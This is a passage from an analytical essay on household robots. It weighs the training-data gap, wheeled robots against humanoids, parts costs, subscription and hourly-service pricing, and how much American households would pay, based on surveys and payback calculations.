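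Robots have kept improving at these tasks. In April 2026 a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era peeled an orange with its bare hands, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). Physical Intelligence's robot had needed a tool to do that. But *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) warns that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts. After a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record that April, Brooks told Scientific American that people who see a robot do one thing well wrongly assume it has a person's general competence. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) shows that a robot folding a single towel was still news in December 2026.

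### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks robots lack data more than anything else. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that trained a large AI model, while the largest robot dataset at the time held about one year of recordings. As a warning rather than a forecast, he notes that at the current rate of collection, a general-purpose robot would be ready in 100,000 years.

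For the 100,000 years, Goldberg cites a social media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. In an interview in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), however, he describes the figure as his own calculation from text alone. The text version is easy to check. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. Someone who never stopped reading would then get through about 205 million tokens a year:

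years of reading = training tokens ÷ (1.3 × 300 × 60 × 8,760)

| Text used in training | Reading nonstop | Reading eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion tokens | 9,800 years | 29,000 years |
| 20 trillion tokens | 98,000 years | 293,000 years |

Sawtell-Rickson estimates about 20,000 years. Developers now train large models on tens of trillions of tokens, so Goldberg's figure is a reasonable estimate of reading time, but reading time may not be the right measure. An hour of robot data includes video and the position of every motor, which is far more raw information than an hour of text, though much of it is repetitive. Also, as Holson points out, developers often begin with a model that has already learned from text and images what a teapot is and what it is for, so robot data doesn't have to teach it everything.

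Goldberg considers three ways to close the gap and finds problems with all of them. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but researchers can't yet recover precise finger movements from it. Simulation works well for walking and backflips but fails for handling objects, because tiny errors in friction or shape can make a robot drop a glass. Remote operation gives accurate data, but eight hours of work yields only eight hours of recordings.

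Since then, companies have collected data much faster. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced a dataset of 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, that was growing by 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026 it had passed half a million hours, or 57 years, according to Generalist's *GEN-1*. The company gathered the data for this initial training without robots, by having people wear inexpensive recording devices while they went about their activities.

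At 10,000 hours a week, reaching 100,000 years of data would still take about 1,700 years, and the increase between November and April shows no clear sign of accelerating. But the rate depends mainly on money, and the amount needed is large but not prohibitive. If 100,000 people each recorded 2,000 hours a year, they would finish in a little over four years. Paying them $20 an hour would cost about $17.5 billion, or $1,750 per robot if companies sold ten million robots.

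Robots may not need anything like that much data, either. Generalist found that its models' errors in predicting the next movement fell in a regular way as the amount of training data grew:

*L*(*D*) = (*K*/*D*)^*α*

*D* is the amount of data, *L* is the error after the model has had further training for a particular kind of task, and *K* and *α* are constants that Generalist estimates from its experiments. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by 2^(−*α*), just as each doubling of output multiplies the cost by a fixed factor in Wright's law. The company can therefore estimate how much more data it needs to reach a given error. More data also raised success rates on real robots in blind comparisons. However, these results come from a company that sells robot AI, and a smaller prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will clean a kitchen well. Generalist also found that the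 quality and variety of the data mattered more than the amount.

Generalist's next model, GEN-1, had an average success rate of 99% on a set of tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, up from 64% for GEN-0. It needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. Generalist had also improved its methods, so more data doesn't explain all of the improvement, and the company says that some other tasks fell short of 99%. In August 2026 it released GEN-1.5, which can attempt a new task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds (Harvey, 2026, *Watch Once, Learn Fast*). Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that the model succeeded 59% of the time across ten simple, short tasks, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of data per task.

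These results weaken the assumption that robots need as much data as language models, but they don't show how much data a robot needs to work unaided in any home. Holson says each step towards handling more varied conditions seems to take about ten times as much data.

Goldberg's solution is to put robots to work on narrow jobs, make them reliable with conventional engineering, and collect data as they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years this way while its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels. For household robots, this approach would make data collection depend partly on the price of the body. Before companies could learn from thousands of homes, families would have to buy or rent robots that can do only a few chores, and they are more likely to do so if the robots are cheap.

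Experts' forecasts differ widely. In September 2025 Goldberg said that humanoids would not be working as butlers or surgeons within ten years. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave 2030 as his median estimate for when robots will run households entirely by themselves. Each man's forecast favours the approach his own company takes.

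### What would prove each side wrong

If the body is the obstacle, AI should become good enough for housework while robots stay too expensive for most homes. Wealthy households and businesses would have robots that work well, and prices would fall only gradually as factories gained experience. If the controller is the obstacle, cheap robots should go on sale in growing numbers but be able to do little around the house. The market at the end of 2026 looks more like the second case. Unitree's walking humanoids are already cheap, but no company has shown that its robot can do the housework in an ordinary home by itself.

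How quickly robots could become affordable also depends on whether good AI or cheap bodies come first. If good AI comes last, factories will already be making cheap bodies, and software updates might even improve robots that people already own. *π0.7*, a paper on a later Physical Intelligence model, describes skills that transfer from one kind of robot body to another, which would help such a change happen quickly. A shortage of good bodies would take longer to overcome because companies have to build every motor and gearbox.

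Evidence Engineering says its case would be weaker if a major car-parts supplier sold a complete actuator for less than $500, which it says to watch for in 2027 or 2028. It says the same of a contract for a precision manufacturer to supply a humanoid company with cycloidal gearboxes. These are an alternative to harmonic drives, the precision gearboxes whose supply it considers too limited. Anderton's claim would fail if durable robots sold for well under $40,000 and had a working second-hand market, but most households still didn't want them because they could do too little.

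Brooks would be wrong if a company made a profit from dexterous humanoids before the autumn of 2035. But he also expects people to start calling robots with wheels and simple grippers "humanoids". If a machine like that did the laundry in 2032, his prediction about today's humanoids could still hold, though the distinction would matter little to a family that wanted its laundry done. Goldberg accepts that general-purpose robots will come eventually, so only an early arrival would refute him. A robot that could handle most housework by 2035 would refute him, especially if it had learned from hundreds of years of data rather than 100,000 years.

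Both groups of sceptics could be partly right because of hands. Brooks says nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work, and Holson says touch sensors are more expensive and more delicate than cameras. The body can stay fairly cheap if cameras and simple grippers are enough for housework, but otherwise even an excellent controller will need expensive hands.

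## The case for simpler machines than humanoids

Several American startups are avoiding the cost of five-fingered hands by building robots without them, and most have left out legs as well. They expect the first robot that sells in large numbers for housework to have wheels, simple grippers and a short list of chores. If they are right, fewer costs need to fall before a household robot becomes affordable, because it won't need legs or fingers.

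### What each simplification saves

Legs contain many of a humanoid's joints and usually its strongest motors. Shen, Ramos Salinas and colleagues (2026), in *Arcadian*, describe an open-source humanoid from the University of Michigan with 19 powered joints, ten of them in the legs. The strongest leg motors produce up to 40 newton-metres of turning force, compared with 7 for those in the arms. A wheeled robot can replace all ten leg motors with three: two for the wheels and one for a telescoping column that raises and lowers the arms.

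Wheels also make balance much easier. A humanoid needs power to stay standing, and if the power fails it can fall on a child or a pet. Sunday says its wheeled robot, Memo, stays upright when someone cuts the power.

Simple grippers save even more joints. NEO has 44 in its hands alone. Weave Robotics' home robot, Isaac 1, has 21 in its whole body and only two in its hands, according to specifications that Humanoid.Guide's *Isaac 1* marks as unverified. Brooks's complaint that nobody has built strong, durable jointed fingers doesn't apply to a claw, though a claw can't do everything a hand can.

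Limiting a robot to a few chores makes its controller cheaper, because developers have fewer tasks to collect data for and test. They can also choose chores where mistakes do little harm. Kyle Vogt, who used to run the self-driving car company Cruise and now heads The Bot Company, argues that a home robot needs to succeed only 90 to 99% of the time, compared with at least 99.999% for a self-driving car, because a car's failures can kill people while a home robot's might leave a toy on the floor (reported in Asplund, *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba*).

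Vogt's standard is reasonable for toys but too low for glasses or anything that could injure someone. A robot that put away twenty glasses a day and mishandled 1% of them would have about six accidents a month. A company that relies on this argument therefore has to exclude tasks that involve fragile objects or could injure someone.

A simple body doesn't reduce the need for data if the list of chores is long. Sunday wants Memo to clear tables, load dishwashers, fold socks and make espresso. When the company launched in November 2025, its investor Eric Vishria said, "We have about one-millionth of the data we need" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Sunday may save a lot on the body, but its controller has to solve many of the same problems as a humanoid's.

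### The robots and their terms

Weave designed Isaac 1 to do only a few chores. It picks up dirty clothes, folds clean ones and puts them away, makes the bed, and tidies shoes and toys, but it doesn't load or run the washing machine. It costs $7,999, or $449 a month, according to The Next Web's *Weave’s $7,999 Isaac 1 bets home robots don’t need legs or fingers*. It runs for about eight hours on a charge, twice as long as NEO. Weave planned to begin deliveries in California in September 2026 and in the rest of the United States in 2027.

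A remote operator can take over when Isaac 1 gets stuck. Weave might keep the cost of this help down by having operators make brief corrections, as they do for its earlier robot, Isaac 0, which stays in one place and folds laundry. New Atlas reports that Isaac 0 can fold T-shirts, shorts and long-sleeved tops by itself but needs help with trousers, underwear and pillowcases. eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* describes how a Weave employee looks through the robot's cameras, makes a correction that takes 5 to 10 seconds, and hands control back.

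Suppose a household's laundry needs 100 ten-second corrections a month. That is about 17 minutes of work, which costs less than $6 at $20 an hour. Weave would also have to pay operators while they waited for the next call, but this could still cost far less than having a person steer the robot through whole chores.

Isaac 1's subscription is surprisingly expensive relative to its purchase price, though. Its purchase price is 60% lower than NEO's, but its monthly fee is only 10% lower. A subscriber would pay the purchase price of an Isaac 1 in 18 months and that of a NEO in 40. Weave may expect high repair and support costs, or it may have based the fee on NEO's. PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* calls both the price and the monthly fee a major expense for most households.

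Sunday and The Bot Company are both aiming for less than $10,000 per robot, according to Asplund. Sunday's robot, Memo, has a wheeled base, three-fingered grippers and a column that lets it reach from the floor to a height of about seven feet. Sunday trains it to do most tasks at half a person's natural pace. The company planned to test Memo in 50 homes in late 2026 and start selling it only afterward. It says that building one by hand costs about $20,000 and that large-scale manufacturing will cut that by at least half.

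Even if Sunday halved the cost, it would make almost no gross margin at a price just below $10,000. At a 40% margin, a $10,000 robot can cost no more than $6,000 to produce, a reduction of 70%. If the cost fell by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, this would take about 5.4 doublings, from 50 robots to about 2,100. The target therefore looks reachable, although parts that other industries already buy in huge numbers would fall in cost more slowly.

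The Bot Company has revealed less. Investors valued it at $2 billion in March 2025, before it had shown a prototype (Wessling (2025), in *The Bot Company, led by Kyle Vogt, brings in another $150M*). Asplund describes its robot as roughly six feet tall, on a base with treads. In June 2026 a San Francisco Airbnb host was suing the company for $12,000, alleging that it had booked a home under false pretences and used the home to develop household robots (Popa (2026), in *Kyle Vogt's Bot Company is being sued*).

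The Nori A3 costs $1,688, about a fifth as much as Isaac 1. It has two arms on a wheeled base with a lift, and its maker has shipped it to customers since July 2026. In *Nori A3*, the company's founder, Li (2026), explains how he kept the price down. The robot uses mass-produced servos, small units that combine a motor, gears and a position sensor, instead of industrial actuators. Its onboard computer is a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board machine, and the larger AI models run on another computer over a network.

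Cheap servos often burn out. If a joint pushes against something that won't move, its motor keeps drawing a heavy current and overheats. Nori's software blocks commands that would take a joint beyond its range, and reduces the force when the current is high but the joint isn't moving. It also shuts down all the motors if any reaches 59°C, one degree below the temperature at which damage begins. The software uses the current in the gripper's motor to estimate how hard the robot is gripping, which avoids the cost of a force sensor.

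Li says this eliminates the main cause of failure, but he hasn't yet published measurements of the robot's precision or of how often the protections activate. Each arm can lift only 1.5 kilograms. The founder introduced the robot on the forum Hacker News in *Launch HN*, posting as AntonioLi, and one reader there blamed the servos for jerky movements in the videos.

The price includes assembly, a warranty and support, but the robot can't do a household's chores out of the box. Li built it for developers and researchers, who can steer it through a task to record training data. In *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*, Ghoshal (2026) also warns readers that the robot may not be for them. Still, some people would pay for a robot that does very little. One Hacker News reader called it an "easy $2000 buy" if it could just move things off the floor so that a robot vacuum could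 run.

### What open designs show about parts costs

Companies rarely publish their production costs, but researchers who release open-source robots often publish full parts lists. Anjaria, Erciyes and colleagues (2026), in *YOR*, built a wheeled robot with a lift and two arms from parts costing about $9,250. They chose wheels partly because controlling balance is complex. With a person steering it, YOR loaded a dishwasher and watered plants. The two arms cost $2,500 each and the four motorised wheel units about $625 each, together roughly 80% of the total.

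Hugging Face's *LeRobot Humanoid* (2026) describes a two-legged robot with about $2,500 in parts. It does not have an upper body yet, and the company warns that it is not a finished consumer product. The parts for the legs alone cost about $800 more than a complete, assembled Nori A3.

| Open design | What the cost covers | Cost to build | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLeRobot | Wheeled base, two light arms | $660 | Li |
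| LeRobot Humanoid | Two legs | $2,500 | Hugging Face |
| TidyBot++ | Wheeled base, one arm | $5,000 to $6,000 | Li |
| Arcadian | Legs, waist and arms, without hands | $6,800 | Shen and colleagues |
| YOR | Wheeled base, lift, two arms with grippers | $9,250 | Anjaria and colleagues |

Arcadian has legs but costs less than the wheeled YOR, mostly because its arms are simpler. They have four joints each and no hands, while YOR has ready-made commercial arms with six joints each, plus grippers. Arcadian is also only 1.11 metres tall at the shoulder, and its builders print some of its gears from reinforced nylon. Leaving out legs saves money, but a wheeled robot can still be expensive if it needs good arms.

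These figures leave out much of what a household would pay for. Students and researchers assemble the robots themselves, and the parts lists don't include their time. A company would have to pay for assembly, safety testing, warranty repairs and customer support, and would want a profit. If assembly and overhead added $3,000 to YOR's parts cost and the maker kept a 40% gross margin, the robot would sell for about $20,400, slightly more than NEO.

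On the other hand, a laboratory that builds one robot pays far more for parts than a company that orders thousands. Unitree sells the R1, a complete humanoid, for less than it costs to build an Arcadian. A wheeled robot as capable as YOR could therefore sell for much less than $20,400 if a large manufacturer made its own arms.

### The robot vacuum as a precedent

Asplund argues that only the robot vacuum has found a large market in three decades of consumer robotics. It does a simple job, is affordable and requires people to change their habits very little. iRobot sold more than 50 million Roombas and had revenue of $1.6 billion in 2021.

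Even so, after more than twenty years, the Roomba had reached only a minority of American homes. The United States alone has roughly 130 million households, and many Roombas went to other countries or replaced worn-out ones. Roomba sales also didn't keep iRobot from filing for bankruptcy protection in December 2025, after Amazon's planned acquisition of the company fell through. A robot can be cheap and useful at one job without most households wanting it, so a low price for Isaac 1 or Memo wouldn't guarantee a mass market.

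The success of robot vacuums could also count against Weave. Sacra points out that if robots with one narrow job work well, several cheap ones might be better than Weave's $7,999 laundry robot, Isaac 0. The American company Matic sells a floor-cleaning robot for $1,245. In *2035 Homes*, Koetsier (2026) asks whether a home in 2035 will have one humanoid or ten specialised robots. Ten robots at Matic's price would cost $12,450, well below the price of a NEO. But cleaning floors is unusually easy for a robot, and Isaac 0, which only folds laundry, costs more than six times as much as Matic's machine.

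### The dispute over the human form

Many people say they would prefer specialised robots to a humanoid. In *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*, Radka, Layne and Cakmak showed 76 people in the United States and Britain AI-generated pictures of a humanoid and a specialised robot helping older people with each of eight tasks. In the first study, 45% preferred a set of specialised robots and 37.5% preferred one humanoid. In the second, 58% put the specialised robots first and about 36% put the humanoid first.

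The samples were small, and the gap in the first study was only three people. Preferences also varied by task. Far more people chose specialised machines for vacuuming and for getting up and down stairs, for which they can already buy a robot vacuum or a stairlift. More people chose the humanoid for laundry, cooking and dressing, for which the specialised robots in the pictures were largely speculative. That is less encouraging for Weave, although none of the pictures showed a robot like Isaac 1. Participants judged from pictures and were told they could assume that every robot had passed extensive testing.

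People with more experience of assistive robots were more negative about humanoids. Radka and colleagues asked a panel of six people with disabilities whether they would like a humanoid to help with everyday tasks, and all six said no. One compared the idea to building a self-driving car by putting a humanoid in the driver's seat.

Supporters of humanoids reply that homes are built for human bodies. Asplund says 1X gave NEO its form to cope with stairs, doorways, cabinets, countertops and shelves. Hugging Face values human-scale robots because they can use the same objects and tools as people.

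Stairs are the strongest reason for legs. If the bedrooms are upstairs and the washing machine is downstairs, Isaac 1 can't move clothes between them, and at 40 kilograms it is too heavy for many owners to carry. The Nori A3 weighs half as much. Counters and cupboards are a weaker reason, because a lift can raise a robot's arms to the right height. Chris Paxton, a roboticist who works for the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, thinks wheels are probably worth using even though they can't climb stairs, because they need fewer parts and break less often. In It Can Think's *Rise of the Cheap Robots*, he adds that a robot climbing stairs by itself would be a safety risk anyway.

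Humanoids might also benefit more from mass production, since one design could serve homes, factories and warehouses. Suppose NEO and Isaac 1 had reached their current prices at the same cumulative output, and prices followed costs. If 1X then increased its cumulative output tenfold while Weave's stayed the same, a 20% learning rate would cut NEO's price to about $9,500. NEO would still cost more than one Isaac 1, but less than two simple robots priced like Isaac 1.

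The humanoid's advantage would be smaller if both kinds of robot used the same motors, because orders for either would make those motors cheaper. If households needed several simple robots to replace one humanoid, its advantage would grow. But the humanoid would have to do all those jobs well, and Asplund reports that NEO, a humanoid, currently takes about two minutes to fold a sweater and five to load three dishes.

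### Where the views part

The optimists, the sceptics and the makers of simple robots disagree about how much households will pay. A subscription of $449 a month might sell to wealthy families but be too expensive for most others. They also disagree about how quickly the cost of the body will fall. Todd's $2,000 humanoid depends on production in enormous numbers, while the makers of simple robots can reach their target prices with much smaller cost reductions.

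A short working life could cancel out that advantage. If Isaac 1 lasted only two years, the length of Isaac 0's warranty, its purchase price would work out to $333 a month, the same as a $20,000 NEO that lasted five years. If Isaac 1 lasted eight years, the figure would fall to $83. By July 2026, Isaac 0 robots had worked just over 2,000 hours in total, or less than three months of continuous use for a single robot. That is too little to show how long they last.

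A robot that does only a few chores should need less data and computing, which would lower the cost of its controller. The amount of human help it needs may affect the cost more. At $20 an hour, twenty hours of remote operation a month would cost $400, three times the monthly cost of an Isaac 1 if its price is spread over five years. If a few ten-second corrections were enough, even a fairly expensive body could be affordable.

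## How much an ordinary household would pay

Most Americans say they would pay much less for a household robot than a humanoid like NEO costs. In November 2025, soon after 1X opened pre-orders, the consulting firm Altman Solon published *Humanoid Home Robots*, a report on a survey of more than 1,000 American consumers. Although 65% were interested in owning an advanced home robot, 69% would not pay more than $5,000, including 25% who would not buy one at any price. About 5% would pay $10,000 or more.

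That leaves up to 26% who might pay between $5,000 and $10,000, a range that includes the price of Weave's Isaac 1. Even the 5% would be a large market at first. The United States has about 138 million households, so 5% of them would buy nearly 7 million robots, more than 400 times Denain and Rivière's estimate of the number of humanoids made worldwide in 2025. But people who tell a pollster they would spend $10,000 may not actually do so.

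An earlier poll found less willingness to pay. The polling company YouGov questioned 1,247 American adults on January 30 and 31, 2025, nine months before NEO's launch, about a robot to help with household tasks. The answers varied with income:

| Income | Would pay up to $1,000 | Would pay $1,001 to $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $40,000 | 61% | 14% |
| $40,000 to $79,999 | 58% | 24% |
| $80,000 and over | 37% | 38% |

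In the middle group, only 8% would pay more than $5,000. Some respondents may have been thinking of something like a robot vacuum, since they most wanted help with cleaning floors (93%). Altman Solon asked about advanced robots, but only 15% of its respondents said they were very or extremely familiar with them. Few people in either survey are likely to have seen a robot do housework reliably, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would pay for one that did.

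### How soon a robot would have to pay for itself

In Altman Solon's survey, 54% of people expected a robot to save them six hours a week or less, and 61% would pay at most $14 for each hour saved. The firm multiplies the hours by the hourly rate over a year and gets "nearly $5,000 in value". It compares this with the price most people would accept, which is no more than $5,000.

The comparison contains a slip. Six hours a week at $14 an hour comes to $4,368 a year, and the robot would deliver that benefit every year, while the household would pay the $5,000 only once. The payback period is the time a purchase takes to return its price:

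payback period = price ÷ yearly benefit = $5,000 ÷ $4,368 ≈ 1.1 years

In effect, these respondents want a robot to pay for itself in about a year. If it lasted five years, it would save them time worth almost $22,000. A household that borrowed the $5,000 could pay more than 80% interest a year and still break even.

Altman Solon calls its calculation conservative, but it uses the most hours these respondents expected to save each week (six) and the most they would pay for each hour ($14). Someone who expects to save three hours a week and values each at $10 would get $1,560 worth of time a year from the robot, and would need more than three years to recover $5,000.

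Households also have good reasons to want a quick payback. The robot might not work well, it might break after two years, or a better one might come out soon. Falling prices also make waiting more attractive. If the price of a $20,000 robot is dropping by 20% a year, a household that waits a year saves $4,000, nearly as much as the $4,368 of time it spends doing its own chores. The steep learning curve that optimists hope for could therefore lead some early customers to wait.

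### What the saved hours are worth

Instead of asking people what they would pay, one can estimate what the time is worth to them. The newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning #14* did this for American households in July 2026. It assumes that a typical person values an hour at $19, that a robot lasts five years, and that households want it to pay for itself in two and a half. The highest acceptable price is then

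*P*max = 52 × *s* × *v* × *T*

where *s* is the number of hours the robot saves each week, *v* is the value of an hour, and *T* is the payback period in years.

The newsletter's calculation doesn't mention running costs. If upkeep, computing and power cost *R* a year, the household gains only what is left after paying them:

*P*max = *T* × (52 × *s* × *v* − *R*)

The table shows the highest price a household would pay, with and without running costs of $80 a month. The last column uses the less generous terms implied by Altman Solon's survey, with time worth $14 an hour and a payback period of one year.

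| Hours saved a week | Value of the time per year | Highest price, no running costs | Highest price, $80 a month running costs | Highest price on the survey's terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $988 | $2,470 | $70 | $728 |
| 2 | $1,976 | $4,940 | $2,540 | $1,456 |
| 5 | $4,940 | $12,350 | $9,950 | $3,640 |
| 10 | $9,880 | $24,700 | $22,300 | $7,280 |

Running costs matter most for the least useful robots. A robot that saved an hour a week would hardly be worth having, even for free, if it cost $80 a month to run. It would have to cost much less than that, which might be possible for a simple machine.

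To estimate sales, the newsletter assigns a higher value to time in households with higher incomes. It caps that value at $40 an hour because a richer household could hire a person at about that rate. It then assumes that 35% of the households for which the robot is worthwhile would buy it in the pessimistic case, 60% in the base case and about 90% in the most optimistic case. The last figure is the share of homes with a microwave oven. The resulting estimates are ceilings that sales might eventually reach, and the newsletter doesn't give a date for them.

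On these assumptions, a robot that saved one hour a week could sell widely at $1,000 to $2,000. If it saved two hours, many households would spend a significant amount on one. If it saved five, robots could be common even if they were expensive. A robot that saved ten hours could sell in huge numbers at $10,000, and doubling the price to $20,000 would lose only about a third of the customers. Nobody would buy one for $100,000, however much time it saved.

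A better controller can make up for an expensive body. Suppose a robot costs $12,000 to produce and the maker needs a gross margin of 40%. To sell it for $5,000, the maker must cut the production cost to $3,000. At a 20% learning rate, that takes about 6.2 doublings of cumulative output, or a 74-fold increase. If better AI raised the time saved from two hours a week to five, the household could pay about $10,000 for the robot after accounting for running costs. The production cost would then only have to fall to $6,000, which takes a roughly ninefold increase in cumulative output.

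### Which assumptions carry the result

*The Value of Time in the United States* (Goldszmidt, List and colleagues, 2020) is the source of the $19. It used experiments in which the ride-hailing company Lyft randomly varied the prices and waiting times it showed to 3.7 million customers in 13 cities. Raising the price by 1% reduced bookings by 0.59%, and lengthening the wait by 1% reduced them by 0.043%. A 1% longer wait therefore deterred customers about as much as a 0.073% higher price. For a $13.30 ride with a three-minute wait, that would mean paying about one cent to avoid 1.8 seconds of waiting, or about $19 an hour.

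Waiting for a car is very different from folding laundry, though. Goldszmidt and colleagues found that people valued their time 50% more during the commuting peaks than at other times, and 10% more on weekdays than at weekends. Most housework can wait until an evening or a Sunday, and some people enjoy cooking. But their figure is in 2015 dollars, and adjusting for inflation would raise it to about $26. The newsletter gives $14 to $19 as a plausible range. At $14, which is also the limit that 61% of Altman Solon's respondents gave, every price before running costs falls by about a quarter.

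A robot could save people at most the hours they now spend on housework. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-1. Time spent in detailed primary activities*, Americans aged 15 and over spent an average of 1.99 hours a day on household activities in 2025. A household with two such people, about the national average, spends roughly 28 hours a week on them. That total includes 7.8 hours of cooking, 4.6 of cleaning rooms, 2.4 of laundry and 2.1 of cleaning up the kitchen, as well as time spent on gardening, pets, repairs and paperwork.

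Indoor cleaning, laundry and kitchen clean-up take a little over nine hours in total, excluding cooking. To save ten hours, a robot would have to do all of this without supervision, plus some other work. A robot that only did laundry could save at most 2.4 hours, and Isaac 1 would save less than that on laundry because its owner still has to use the washing machine. Most buyers would also lose some time telling the robot what to do and where things go, and clearing up its mistakes.

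The newsletter is most optimistic about robots that pick things up and put them away. It estimates that these tasks take a household five and a half hours a week, and that 60 million households would value a robot that could do them all at $10,000. If the robot saved only two of those hours, $5,000 would still be a reasonable price for many people. Whether it saves two hours or all five and a half depends mostly on the controller.

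The assumed buying rates have the least support. Even the pessimistic rate of 35% is more than double the share of Americans who own a robot vacuum, which YouGov's *How Americans use and replace their vacuum cleaners* puts at 15%. About a third of the increase in predicted sales when a robot saves five hours instead of two comes from the newsletter's assumption that a larger share of households will buy a more useful robot.

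The newsletter's model also implies that about 50 million households would eventually buy something like Matic's $1,245 floor cleaner, which might save an hour a week, but the newsletter acknowledges that Matic has not sold that many. It suggests that sales may take time, or that people who hire cleaners already have their floors vacuumed. Households may also value an hour of vacuuming at much less than $19. If so, the model overestimates demand for larger robots too.

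### What households already spend

A robot that saves time could be worth its price to a family that still can't afford it, because saved time helps pay the bill only if the family uses it to earn money or stops paying a cleaner. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026), the middle fifth of American households averaged $78,584 in pre-tax income and $68,983 in spending. NEO's subscription would add $499 a month, or $5,988 a year, which is almost 9% of that spending.

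Appliances are a poor precedent for such a large expense. The average household spent $385 on major appliances in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and a year of the NEO subscription costs about fifteen times that.

Ordinary households already pay for expensive machines in the form of cars. In 2025 the average household spent $5,023 on buying vehicles, $2,503 on fuel and $4,765 on other vehicle costs. That is about $12,300 a year, twice the cost of the NEO subscription. But many people need a car to get to work, and a car keeps some resale value. Few families could give up a car because they had bought a robot, so the robot would usually be an added expense.

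Human cleaners are the closest comparison. The personal finance site Moneywise cites prices of $25 to $80 an hour and calculates that a $100 weekly visit costs $5,200 a year, more than 8% of a typical worker's earnings. NEO's subscription costs about $800 a year more than that. Some households do pay this much for cleaning. The market research article *U.S. Residential Maid Services Industry Is Now Worth $17 Billion* estimates that 16% of American households use a cleaning service, twice the share in 2012, and that households are likely to use one once their income reaches about $80,000.

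This income is close to the middle for American households, yet five households in six don't use a cleaning service. For most middle-income families, a robot that costs as much as a weekly cleaner would be a new expense, one they have so far chosen to avoid. It would have to cost much less or do much more than a weekly cleaner. A robot kept in the house can do more, because it can wash up and tidy every day.

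### Renting a robot or hiring one by the hour

With a subscription, a household doesn't have to find thousands of dollars at once. The household also has less reason to want a quick payback, because it can cancel if the robot disappoints and the maker bears most of the loss if the robot breaks. Even so, more of Altman Solon's respondents preferred buying outright (37%) than subscribing (24%).

A subscription also has to be worth its fee every month. The number of hours a robot must save each week to justify the fee is

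*s* = 12 × monthly fee ÷ (52 × *v*)

| Subscription | Hours a week, time worth $19 an hour | Hours a week, time worth $14 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac 1, $449 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| NEO, $499 | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| Figure 03, $600 (forecast) | 7.3 | 9.9 |

These targets are demanding. To justify its rental fee, Isaac 1 would have to save more than twice the time an average household spends on laundry, although it also makes the bed and tidies up. A household that bought it for $7,999 would need to save only 3.2 hours a week to recover the price in two and a half years, excluding running costs. At current fees, renting lowers the initial payment but requires the robot to save more time each week to be worth the money.

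Hiring a robot by the visit lets households share its cost. In late July 2026, the startup Tau Robotics began sending humanoids to clean San Francisco homes for $30 an hour, according to Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026). CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes a pilot open to 1,000 households, with robots that cost $50,000 each to make. By December, Tau also served Los Angeles and offered visits of one to three hours (Maxam, *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, 2026).

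Sharing a robot among homes spreads the cost of its body over more hours of work. If a $50,000 robot lasted three years and worked five hours a week in one home, its body would cost about $64 an hour. If it worked thirty hours a week in many homes, fifty weeks a year, its body would cost about $11 an hour. A one-hour visit every two weeks costs the customer $65 a month, far less than any of the subscriptions.

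Sharing doesn't reduce the cost of human help, however. When the service began, each robot had its own remote operator for the whole visit, according to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*. If the operator costs $20 an hour and the body $11, Tau spends more than the $30 it charges, even before paying for repairs or the minivan that brings the robot. Maxam reports that the company usually sends two robots, and if the $30 covers both, Tau loses much more.

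Tau has a reason to accept losses, because it uses video from customers' homes to train its AI. Its chief executive, Alex Koch, told CBS News that he expected to phase out the operators around 2028 or 2029, but Goldberg told CBS that robots would need another decade to clean homes effectively. Until one operator can look after several robots, the price of $30 an hour is better evidence of what customers will pay than of what the service costs.

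An hour of robot cleaning doesn't necessarily save the customer an hour. An adult has to stay home throughout the visit, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. If two robots together did as much in an hour as the customer would have done, the price would be $30 per hour saved. That is well above $19, though near the bottom of the range for human cleaners. Koch says many of the first customers had rarely or never hired a cleaner, though some may have wanted to see the robots at work. The whole fleet was only eight machines in August, and most were reserved for development.

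### Where wages are low

In countries with low wages, a robot has to compete with cheaper human labor. The Chinese startup X Square sends wheeled robots to tidy homes in Beijing and Shenzhen. Hu (2026) tried the service in May for *China's X Square Launches Home Cleaning Robot Service in Beijing, Shenzhen*. Three hours cost 148 yuan ($21.80), about the same as a regular cleaner on the same booking site. The robot took about six minutes to arrange four books and couldn't sweep or mop.

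Another account of the service, Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Robot Cleaners Leave the Lab for China's Living Rooms*, says the 149-yuan price includes a human cleaner who works alongside the robot, so customers pay almost nothing extra for the machine. The first customers in Shenzhen paid even less. One resident quoted in the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *China’s first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* said a three-hour session in March cost 74 yuan. X Square, like Tau, gains training data from each visit.

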